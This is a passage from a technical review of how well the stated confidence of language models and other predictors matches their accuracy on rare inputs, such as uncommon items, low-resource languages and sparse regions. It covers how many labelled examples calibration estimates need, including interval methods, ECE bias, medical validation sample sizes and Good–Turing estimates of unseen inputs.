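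Ravikumar divided users by the popularity of an item that they had actually chosen, which he withheld from the models. On Amazon, Mistral Large's hit rate was 52.1% for users whose withheld item was popular and 28.2% for users whose item was rare. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average confidence barely moved. The ECE rose for all four models:

| Model | ECE, popular items | ECE, rare items |
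|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.331 | 0.496 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.418 | 0.571 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.238 | 0.349 |

On Yelp the differences were smaller, and Llama's ECE was slightly lower for rare items.

Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% across all combinations of model and catalogue, while the hit rate ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident on MovieLens, whose films are well known. Their stated confidence was 78% to 86%, but at least 97% of the films existed. This pattern resembles the constructed example in which a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7.

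These results call for caution because the groups are based on the popularity of the user's withheld item, not of the items the model recommended. Ravikumar also suspects that the prompt led the models to rate how good a recommendation was, not how likely the item was to exist. When he reworded the prompt to refer to the catalogue, average confidence on Yelp rose from 75.4% to 85.6% for Llama but fell from 67.2% to 53.0% for Claude, although the hit rate rose for both.

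Ravikumar then tested whether withholding low-confidence recommendations would remove the invented items. He set the thresholds to keep about 80% to 95% of real items. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, the largest reduction in the share of invented items was 1.65 percentage points, and the median was 0.02. In 18 combinations, the share rose. About half of the Amazon recommendations were invented, so a large reduction was possible, but confidence was nearly the same for real and invented items.

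Calibration also worsens with rarity in medical diagnosis. For a model with 32 billion parameters, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones.

### Less common languages

Some languages appear far more often in training data than others, so comparing languages is another way to study rarity. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports the ECE on a translated exam for Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Phi and DeepSeek. All four had a higher ECE in low-resource languages, which have little available text. Qwen 2.5 had an ECE of 27.1% in these languages, compared with 16.7% in high-resource languages. Its accuracy was also lower, at 35.1% compared with 54.9%.

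Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. They gave each model the same questions in English and 13 other languages. For each model, they also found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct, then applied it to the other languages. The table gives changes from English in percentage points, averaged over the models.

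| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

The models' confidence fell about half as much as their accuracy, and they were more overconfident than in English in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. A company that accepted a 5% error rate in English would get 10% in Tamil, and the confidence scores would not show the increase.

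The size of the effect also depended on the task. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so calibration barely changed. On knowledge tests, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3.

The results also depended on who translated the questions. On items translated by people, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and overconfidence rose by 1.9. On items that Du and colleagues translated with a language model, accuracy fell by 0.6 points and overconfidence did not increase. Because the kind of translation varied across tasks and languages, Du and colleagues also tested both versions of the same items. Accuracy was higher on the machine version in all 23 comparisons. A machine-translated test set can therefore hide much of the problem.

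*Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports that miscalibration depends on the task and hardly at all on the language. Across languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015, and sampling noise alone would produce about 0.014. Du and his co-authors found that overconfidence grew by only 0.8 to 1.3 points in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The two results are compatible, since differences that small would be hard to distinguish from the noise in *Zuse*. Because both results are for European languages, they provide little evidence about Tamil or Swahili.

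*Zuse* reports an average calibration error of 0.035 when the error is calculated separately for each data source, more than twice the error on the pooled data. The model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others, so pooling cancelled some of the error.

Models aren't always more overconfident in rarer languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it worded an answer with strong certainty. The error rate was 11% in English and higher in every other language tested, but it was highest in Mandarin, a common language, at 18%.

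Culturally local knowledge can be rare even in a common language. *MSQA* (2026) tests it with questions written natively in each language. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Even the best-calibrated model, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, had an ECE of 34.1%. But such factual questions are also difficult, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rarity.

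### Popular answers to rare questions

Some studies find the most misplaced confidence in popular answers, which seems to contradict the idea that predicted probabilities are least reliable on rare inputs. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked language models who directed various films, who performed various songs and where various basketball players were born. They measured the popularity of a film, person or city by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer.

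For wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of shared articles in all six models. Rank correlations were between 0.14 and 0.66 after adjusting for the popularity of the question and the answer. A model might name a film's producer as its director because the two names often appear together. For basketball players, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. Few articles mention both a player and a city, so the number of shared articles varies little.

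ChatGPT's wrong answers were typically less popular than the correct ones for films, but more popular for basketball. When it named the wrong director, the median director named had pages in five language editions, compared with 21 for the correct director. When it named the wrong city for basketball, the median was 186 editions for the city named and 75 for the correct one. Only 13% of the wrong basketball answers were distinct, so the model repeatedly named the same well-known cities.

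A rare question can have a popular answer. A model trained on little text about an obscure player but a lot about a large city may name that city, because many players come from large cities. A rigid model similarly applies to rare inputs whatever holds for common ones. Ni and colleagues' findings therefore don't conflict with the evidence on rare inputs. In their data, confidence was lower for less popular questions when the answer's popularity and the number of shared articles were held fixed, but the relationship was weak. For films and songs, the number of shared articles mattered much more. Confidence thus depended more on how familiar the link between question and answer was than on how rare the question was.

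Familiarity can also be used to improve calibration. Adding the popularity measures to the confidence estimate reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050 across the models and datasets.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option had low, medium or high popularity, but accuracy fell from 45% for low-popularity choices to 3% for high-popularity ones.

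Much of that fall comes from the design of the test. In the four source datasets, only about 4% to 10% of correct answers are highly popular, and several versions of the test deliberately add popular wrong options. Suppose that 7 in 100 questions have a highly popular correct answer, and that every question has one highly popular wrong option. Of the 107 highly popular options, 7 would be correct, so one picked at random would be right about 7% of the time. With three such wrong options per question, it would be right about 2% of the time. In ordinary questions, popular options may be correct much more often, so the same confidence could be justified.

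A better test is to change the wrong options while keeping the question the same. On one of the datasets, Abdallah and colleagues compared randomly chosen wrong options with wrong options that were all more popular than the correct answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed (44.9% to 45.5%), but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. So popular wrong options lower some models' accuracy, but by far less than a fall from 45% to 3%.

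### Is rarity the cause?

Difficulty alone can produce the pattern that these studies attribute to rarity. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supplied the correct probabilities. A narrower margin makes the question harder without making its subject rarer. At the 1-year margin, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.

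Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation for overconfidence on harder questions. Confidence is a noisy indicator of accuracy, so when questions become harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does. They defined difficulty as one minus the best achievable probability of being right and measured how fast overconfidence grew as difficulty increased. A rate of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a rate of 1 means it does not adjust at all. The average rate was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for models trained to reason before answering. Claude Haiku 3 had a rate of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.053.

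Matching inputs on confidence, as Xiong and his co-authors did, does not rule out this explanation. In the earlier example, the subgroup had lower true log-odds than the population, so the event happened less often in the subgroup at the same estimate, although the noise was the same. If the event is a correct answer, lower log-odds mean that the subgroup is harder. The model is then less accurate on the subgroup at the same confidence, even though its estimates there are just as precise.

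Some rare inputs, such as a blurred photograph that could show either of two birds, would be hard no matter how many similar examples were in the training data. Others, such as an ordinary question in Tamil, are hard because the training data contain few examples like them. Rarity causes the error only in the second case, and adjusting for the model's accuracy would then remove part of the effect being measured.

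Distances in a model's own features make it harder to separate rarity from difficulty. Image classifiers tend to place photographs of the same class close together in their last layer. A photograph that the classifier cannot clearly assign to any class may land between these clusters, far from its neighbours, even if the training data contain many similar photographs. Low proximity can therefore indicate difficulty as well as rarity. It also does not indicate a rare class in ImageNet, which has roughly equal numbers of photographs in each class.

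Counts from outside the model avoid this problem, but they are only proxies for what the training data contain. Abdallah and his co-authors found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between entities' Wikipedia page views and the models' internal signals of familiarity. That correlation is fairly strong, but some entities could still be popular on Wikipedia and rare in the training data, or the reverse.

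The strongest evidence that training matters comes from the Tamil results of Du and his co-authors. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Overconfidence grew by 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 models and by 1.5 in those built on Gemma 4. All the models answered the same questions in the same translations, so differences between the questions cannot explain these gaps. The likely reason is that the base models learned different amounts of Tamil, but the study did not measure how much each was trained on.

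A direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the number of examples from one region, and compare its calibration there. Bai and his colleagues came close with simulations of logistic regression, but they varied the total number of examples rather than the number from one region. Yuksekgonul's team proved a related result for atypical inputs. None of the measurements on large models covered here includes such a test. ImageNet-LT comes nearest because its designers chose how many examples of each class to keep, but grouping the results by true class makes them hard to interpret.

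The cause matters more to someone trying to improve the model than to someone deciding whether to trust its confidence on rare inputs. More training data in Tamil could make the model more accurate, but more photographs of birds would not make a blurred one clear. Recalibration could correct the confidence in either case if there are enough labelled examples to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

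## How many labelled examples a calibration estimate needs

Measuring or correcting a model's calibration in a region requires labelled examples from that region. The number needed depends mainly on random sampling error, and a better model or metric changes it little. If a region holds one input in a thousand, a useful estimate can take hundreds of thousands of labels drawn at random from the whole population.

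### The error in an observed frequency

Suppose a region contains n independent labelled examples, and the event happens with probability p in each. Write each label as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A label is then 1 − p above its mean with probability p, and p below its mean with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent labels add up, which gives the number of events a variance of np(1 − p). The observed frequency is that number divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n and its standard error is

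√(p(1 − p)/n).

Only the labelled examples inside the region count towards n, because labels from elsewhere, however many there are, do not make the estimate of the frequency in the region more precise.

A calibration set of 10,000 examples holds about ten from a region with a mass of 0.1%. If the model's answers there are right 80% of the time, the standard error is √(0.16/10) = 0.126. By the normal approximation, 95% of observed frequencies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, a margin of about 0.25. Narrower margins quickly become expensive:

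| Margin at a true rate of 0.8 | Examples in the region | Random draws, region mass 1% | Random draws, region mass 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 62 | 6,200 | 62,000 |
| 0.05 | 246 | 24,600 | 246,000 |
| 0.02 | 1,537 | 153,700 | 1,537,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labelled examples from a region. When inputs are drawn at random, a region with a tenth of the probability mass takes ten times as many draws to yield the same number of examples. Sampling directly from the region avoids those extra draws, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

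The last two columns are averages. A random sample of 246,000 has only about an even chance of containing at least 246 examples from the region, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 273,000. A calibration set of 10,000 may easily contain as few as 4 examples from the region or as many as 17.

### What ten examples can show

With only ten examples, the normal approximation is poor. If eight answers are right, it gives an interval from 0.55 to 1.05, even though accuracy cannot exceed 1. If all ten are right, which happens 11% of the time when the true accuracy is 0.8, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point.

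Two other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed frequency lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is calculated from p rather than the observed frequency. The exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a value of p only if that value would give a probability below 2.5% to a count at least as high as the observed one, or to a count at least as low.

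| Method | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right | How often the interval contains a true rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 89% |
| Wilson | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 97% |
| Exact | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.00 | 99% |

The exact interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is, but it is wider than necessary for most values of p. The Wilson interval is narrower and contains the true p close to 95% of the time on average. Both are better than the normal interval in a sparse region.

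Ten correct answers out of ten are weak evidence of a low error rate. If the error rate is e, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when e reaches 26%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore 26%. (The exact two-sided interval extends to 31% because it splits the 5% between its two ends.) Lowering the one-sided bound to 1% would take 299 correct answers with no errors. If the rare inputs make up 0.1% of the data, collecting 299 of them would take about 299,000 random draws.

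Ten examples can still expose a large calibration error, but they usually miss a gap of ten percentage points. Suppose the model is 90% confident throughout the region, and an evaluator flags it as overconfident if six or fewer of the ten answers are right. The evaluator would flag a calibrated model 1.3% of the time. If the true accuracy is 60%, the evaluator would flag the model 62% of the time, but if the true accuracy is 80%, only 12% of the time.

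Apparent miscalibration is harder to interpret when many regions are checked, because some will look miscalibrated by chance. If the inputs are divided into 1,000 regions with ten labelled examples each, and the model's confidence and true accuracy are both 0.8 in every region, about 33 regions will still have five or fewer right answers, an apparent overconfidence of at least 0.3. About 107 will have all ten right. Anyone who reports the observed gaps from only the worst regions will wrongly conclude that the model is seriously miscalibrated there.

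All of this assumes independent examples. If the ten come from two patients, five from each, and labels from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the frequency is three times as large, so the ten examples are as informative as 3.3 independent ones.

In *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, Viti and Holler (2026) study an extreme case, models that predict the probability that each pixel of an image belongs to some object. One image supplies thousands of labels, but neighbouring pixels usually have the same label. Their bound therefore includes a number R for each pixel, the total influence of its label on itself and the pixels after it. If the labels are independent, R is 1 and the variance term in the bound is at most the largest p(1 − p) divided by n. If R is 10 for every pixel, the term is 100 times as large, so 100,000 pixels count for no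 more than 1,000 independent ones. Even with this correction, they obtain useful guarantees from 50 images, because each image contains so many pixels.

### Splitting a region into confidence bins

A region's overall frequency is not enough to check calibration within it, because each confidence level needs its own examples.

Suppose the confidences in a region fall evenly into five bins centred on 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. For a margin of 0.05, the top bin needs 73 examples and the bottom one needs 381, because p(1 − p) is largest near 0.5. Since the bins fill at the same rate, the region needs 5 × 381 = 1,905 examples before the bottom bin has enough. If 0.1% of inputs fall in the region, collecting that many examples takes about 1.9 million random draws. If all five margins must hold together with 95% probability, a standard correction replaces 1.96 with 2.58, which multiplies these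 totals by another 1.7.

Ten examples spread evenly over five bins leave two in each, so the observed frequency in a bin can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Small leaves in a decision tree have the same limitation. Dividing the data further eventually leaves inputs that occur once or never, which is too few to estimate a meaningful frequency.

### Recalibrating a region on its own data

Fitting a separate recalibration map in a small region adds the same noise to the predictions. The simplest such map replaces every prediction in the region with the observed frequency. With ten examples and a true rate of 0.8, the new prediction has a root-mean-square error of 0.126. If the old predictions were all 0.9, their error was only 0.10, so recalibration makes them worse on average.

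This map lowers the mean squared error only if n is larger than p(1 − p) divided by the square of the original gap. At a true rate of 0.8:

| Original gap | Examples needed to break even | Random draws, region mass 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 64,000 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 400,000 |

Large calibration gaps are worth correcting even with very little data, but the size of the gap is unknown, and estimating it takes the same scarce labels as correcting it.

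A more flexible recalibration map adds more noise. Histogram binning with five bins estimates five frequencies, each from about a fifth of the examples. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, but it can still fail in a small region. If all ten labelled answers there are right, the likelihood keeps rising as the temperature falls towards 0, and the fitted map gives every later answer in the region a confidence of 1. At a true accuracy of 0.8, this would happen in about one region in nine.

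Checking the frequency map takes more labels, because its gap on the examples used to fit it is exactly 0, whatever the true rate. An evaluator with ten new examples would compare one noisy frequency with another, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.18.

Some methods have guarantees that hold for any data distribution. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves one for the frequency map, given any fixed division of the inputs into finitely many regions. The guaranteed margin depends on the region with the fewest calibration examples. The main tool is Hoeffding's inequality, under which a frequency from n independent examples has a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²) of missing the true rate by ε or more, whatever the true rate is. The 95% margin for one region with ten examples is 0.43, and it rises to 0.73 if it must hold for 1,000 such regions at once. A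 margin of 0.05 in one region takes 738 examples instead of 246, because the inequality must also cover rates near 0.5 and uses no approximation.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove calibration guarantees for a version of histogram binning that chooses the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of examples. Earlier proofs required separate parts of the data for choosing the edges and estimating the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas use all the data for both, and they show on a set of credit defaults that splitting noticeably hurts performance. Equal-sized bins prevent nearly empty bins, but because they group examples by the model's score, they don't ensure that there are enough examples of a rare disease or an uncommon language.

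Viti and Holler distinguish two kinds of calibration guarantee, each with a permitted error ε and a failure probability α. Under a marginal guarantee, the recalibrated probability for a random new input is within ε of the event frequency among inputs that receive the same probability, except with probability α over the random draw of the calibration set and the input. With α at 5%, this guarantee can hold even if the error always exceeds ε in a bin that receives 0.1% of inputs. A conditional guarantee requires all of the recalibration map's output values to be within ε of their event frequencies simultaneously, so too large an error in a rare bin violates it just as it would in a common one. It still covers a sparse region only if that region has its own bin.

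### Why measured calibration error is too high in small samples

Sampling noise is as likely to raise an observed frequency as to lower it, so it cancels out over many samples. Expected calibration error averages the absolute gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so the noise doesn't cancel and raises the estimated error on average.

In a perfectly calibrated bin with ten predictions of 0.8, the observed frequency equals 0.8 only 30% of the time. It is off by 0.1 in 47% of samples and by at least 0.2 in the other 23%, so the average absolute gap is 0.097 even though the true gap is 0. For larger bins, the normal approximation gives an average gap of √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error, which is 0.032 with 100 examples and 0.010 with 1,000. Dividing the same examples among more bins increases the average gap. If 246 examples from a calibrated region are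 divided evenly among ten bins with rates near 0.8, the ECE is about 0.065.

The bias largely disappears when the true gap is big compared with the noise. If the model is 90% confident and 60% accurate, ten examples give an average measured gap of 0.301, very close to the true 0.3, because the observed frequency almost never lands above 0.9. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the overestimate can therefore differ from model to model, which distorts comparisons between them. It also distorts comparisons between regions. A model that is equally well calibrated in a dense region and a sparse one will usually show a higher ECE in the sparse region, just because that region has fewer test examples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided this when comparing atypical inputs with typical ones, because their five groups were the same size.

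One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the steps for a single bin. The method treats the observed frequency as the true one and considers new frequencies drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and the matching variance. The bias estimate is the amount by which their average gap from the confidence exceeds the observed gap. The 2019 paper calculates the average gap from random draws, while the 2022 paper uses an integral, which is faster.

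In a bin of ten examples, this correction removes only about half of the bias. If all ten answers are right, the estimated variance is 0, so the correction is also 0, and a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 still appears to be off by 0.2. If eight are right, the observed gap is 0 and the corrected gap is −0.10. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that corrected estimates can be negative, but still recommends them for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

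*V-ECE* instead fits a recalibration map on some of the labels and measures how much the map improves the predictions on the others. The true calibration error is the improvement from the best possible map, so the estimate is at most the true error on average. For the absolute gap, the map only has to move each prediction in the right direction. In a small region, it often moves predictions the wrong way because it is fitted to few labels, and the estimate is then much too low.

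The table compares average results for a single bin of ten examples with an accuracy of 0.8. The last column uses a simple version of the method in *V-ECE*. This version fits a frequency on five labels, tests it on the other five, and swaps the halves.

| Confidence | True gap | Plain estimate | With bias subtracted | Fitted and tested on separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
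| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The plain estimate hardly distinguishes the calibrated bin from the miscalibrated one. *V-ECE* proves that no estimator is unbiased, even in the simplest setting, so the choice is between methods that are biased in different directions.

### A test with known probabilities

With real data, nobody can tell how much of a measured calibration error is noise, because the true probabilities are unknown. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated worlds where the true probabilities can be calculated exactly. In one, a memo describes a paper under peer review, and the task is to predict whether the reviewers will accept the paper. In another, a memo describes a company that may default on its debts. Each memo leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome, so the same memo is compatible with either outcome, and the design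 of the world determines how likely each one is.

The researchers then used the true probabilities as a model's predictions. These are perfectly calibrated in every group, so any measured error must come from sampling. They measured multicalibration error rather than ECE. To compute it, they split each group's predictions into ten bins, averaged the difference between label and prediction in each bin, weighted each average by the bin's share of the full dataset, and took the largest absolute value. They used 53 groups in the peer-review world and 45 in the credit world, plus the whole population.

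Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated calibration error at every sample size tested, in both worlds. The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew, and the measure still separated a fitted logistic regression from a much worse predictor that gave everyone the overall event rate. A positive score therefore does not show that a model is miscalibrated. It is more useful to compare the score with what a calibrated model would get on a sample of the same size, which can be simulated by drawing labels from the model's own probabilities.

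A low score would also reveal little about calibration in a sparse region. With 10,000 examples, a region with 0.1% of the mass and a gap of 0.3 contributes 0.0003 to this measure. Noise alone typically contributes about 0.0016 in a group-and-bin combination that holds a tenth of the data and has an event rate of 0.5, so the largest value will nearly always come from a dense part of the data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) also establishes that the number of examples needed to achieve a small error in many groups grows roughly as the inverse cube of the permitted error.

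### Sample sizes in medicine

Medical statisticians have turned this arithmetic into practical guidance for external validation, which means testing a risk model on new patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model of clinical deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated. The 100 calibration curves still varied widely. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%, and for those with a predicted risk of 90%, from about 60% to 100%.

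A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues instead calculate the sample size from the precision the study needs. For the covid model, they aimed for a 95% interval of width 0.3 around the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model.

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the calibration curves |
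|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

Estimating calibration to the target precision requires 949 patients, whereas measuring how well the model ranks patients would require only 347. Riley and colleagues consider 949 a sensible compromise because more than doubling the sample reduces the spread of the calibration curves only a little.

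Rules based on the number of events alone are not enough, because precision also depends on the event rate and on how widely the predictions vary. A calibration slope is hard to estimate from predictions that are nearly the same, just as the slope of a line is hard to judge from points that lie close together. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which models with a very narrow range of predictions had confidence intervals for the slope wider than 1, even with about 500 events. For a deep vein thrombosis model with a wide range of predictions, the average width was 0.46 with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 required 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had the event. In a population where thrombosis was less common, the same width required more patients (3,156) but fewer events (400).

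These figures are for whole populations. If a subgroup makes up 1% of patients, a study would need 94,900 patients to include 949 from that subgroup. Even 949 may be too few, since patients in the same subgroup tend to resemble each other and their predictions may cover a narrower range. Riley and colleagues found that a narrower range raised the requirement for the covid model above 949. Snell and colleagues add that a precise estimate within each tenth of predicted risk would probably need even larger samples.

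### How fast any estimate can improve

Someone might hope that a better estimator than binning would need fewer labels. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit on how well any method can estimate the ECE. The limit is a minimax rate: it describes the average error of the best possible estimator in the worst case that the assumptions allow. With m labelled examples and a model that is wrong a fraction ε of the time, the error shrinks in proportion to

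(Lε/m)^(1/3).

The constant L limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. With L = 1, raising confidence by 0.1 can change the gap by at most 0.1.

The rate comes from a trade-off in the number of bins, B. Within a bin of width 1/B, the gap can vary by up to L/B, so positive and negative gaps can cancel in wide bins. Narrow bins have few examples each, which adds noise of about √(εB/m). Both errors equal (Lε/m)^(1/3) when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3). Wang proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

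Estimating the ECE to within δ therefore takes about Lε/δ³ examples. Halving δ takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many when estimating a single frequency. If a subgroup makes up a share π of the population, random sampling takes 1/π times as many draws, so a 5% minority needs 20 times as many as the whole population. For a region containing 0.1% of the population, with an error rate of 0.2 and L = 1, estimating the ECE to within 0.05 takes about 1,600 examples, or 1.6 million random draws. The calculation with five confidence bins gave a similar figure.

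Wang applies the formula to common benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For a model with an error rate of 15%, the formula gives 0.022 on the full set but 0.084 on a subject with 250 questions. Wang calls this value the verification floor and advises treating smaller differences between models as ties. He lists typical calibration differences of 0.02 to 0.05 for MMLU, which are below the floor for a 250-question subject.

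The rate is more trustworthy than these exact floors. A rate leaves out a constant factor, which Wang sets to 1 without deriving its value, so 0.084 is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a threshold. A direct calculation gives a similar figure. If 250 questions were spread evenly over the 11 bins that the formula recommends, noise would give a calibrated model an ECE of about 0.06. L is also unknown and has to be estimated from the same noisy data. For Llama-3.1-405B on the whole of MMLU, Wang estimates L at 1.41, with an interval from 1.13 to 3.02. The proof of the lower limit also assumes that many of the model's confidences lie close to its average accuracy.

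The limit describes the worst case, in which the gap keeps changing sign as confidence varies. An evaluator who knew that the model was overconfident at every confidence level could estimate the ECE as average confidence minus accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.02 on 250 questions. Wang also shows that if the gap follows a curve with a fixed number of parameters, as it does when a single temperature would correct it, the error shrinks with the square root of m instead of the cube root. Assumptions about the shape of the miscalibration can therefore replace many labels, but a sparse region has too few labels to check those assumptions.

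Estimating calibration requires labelled examples, because a model that answers with 90% confidence produces the same output whether 90% or 60% of its answers are right. Wang proves that, without further assumptions, neither more unlabelled inputs nor another model's assessment of the answers can determine which is the case.

### Upper bounds that hold with certainty attached

Because an estimate of calibration error may be too high or too low, a regulator or a hospital may prefer a bound, such as a statement with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.05. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) construct such bounds for models that predict a yes-or-no event. They note that this is impossible without assumptions about the calibration function, which gives the true event frequency at each score. Even a continuous function may vary so rapidly between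 the observed scores that no estimator gets the error right.

Their first assumption is bounded variation, which limits how much the event frequency can rise and fall in total as the score goes from 0 to 1. If the frequency never falls as the score rises, this total is at most 1. Such a pattern is plausible for a model trained to tell events from non-events, though it may fail in a sparse region that had little influence on training.

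The method fits a step function to some of the labels, penalising the total size of the steps. It then averages the distance between the scores and the step function on the remaining labels, and adds allowances for the errors in both stages. These allowances shrink only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

The second method makes the calibration function smooth instead of assuming that it is. It adds a little random noise to every score before the model reports it, which averages out rapid fluctuations in the function. Noise with a scale of about 0.016 hardly affected how well the models ranked cases in three tests on film reviews, spam and photographs. The theoretical rate improves to the cube root, and this method gave the tightest bounds in the experiments.

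Certifying a calibration error to within 0.01 or 0.02 took about 10 million labelled examples. Ordinary binned ECE, a much simpler method, was competitive on three of four simulated calibration functions. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how much data it received, and a user could not have detected this from the estimate alone.

Collecting 10 million examples from a region with 0.1% of the probability mass would take about 10 billion random draws. A calibration set of 10,000 supplies only about ten examples from that region, which is too few for the bound to be informative. One term in the bound is 3 ln(3/δ)/n, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and n is the number of examples. With δ = 5% and n = 10, that term alone is about 1.2, which is already more than the maximum possible calibration error of 1.

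## What the data can say about inputs seen once or never

Ten labelled examples from a region give a rough frequency, but many inputs have one example or none, such as a patient with a new combination of test results or a question nobody has asked before. Labelled data can show how common such inputs are and how often the event happens among them as a group. Without further assumptions, no amount of data can show the true probability for any one of them.

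### How much is unseen

Suppose a clinic records the diagnoses of 20 patients. Eight have influenza, five have asthma, three have gout, and the other four each have a different diagnosis. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not yet on record is the share of patients whose diagnosis appears only once, which is 4/20, or 20%.

This works because a record picked at random has a 4/20 chance of being a one-off, meaning that its diagnosis does not appear among the other 19. Averaged over many samples, the estimate therefore equals the chance of a new diagnosis after 19 patients, which is nearly the same as after 20. The denominator is the number of patients. Dividing by the seven distinct diagnoses instead gives 57%, which is the share of diagnoses that are one-offs and does not estimate the chance of a new diagnosis.

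Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite a guarantee that the error in the estimated unseen share shrinks roughly as 1/√n for any distribution. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) reports simulations with 100 possible items, first with all items equally common and then with frequencies that fall steadily from item to item. The estimate closely followed the true unseen share in both.

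The estimate depends on what counts as the same input. If the clinic recorded full blood results instead of diagnoses, every record would be unique, and the estimated chance of a new input would be 100%. The same is true of photographs and paragraphs of text.

### Why intervals for single inputs stay wide

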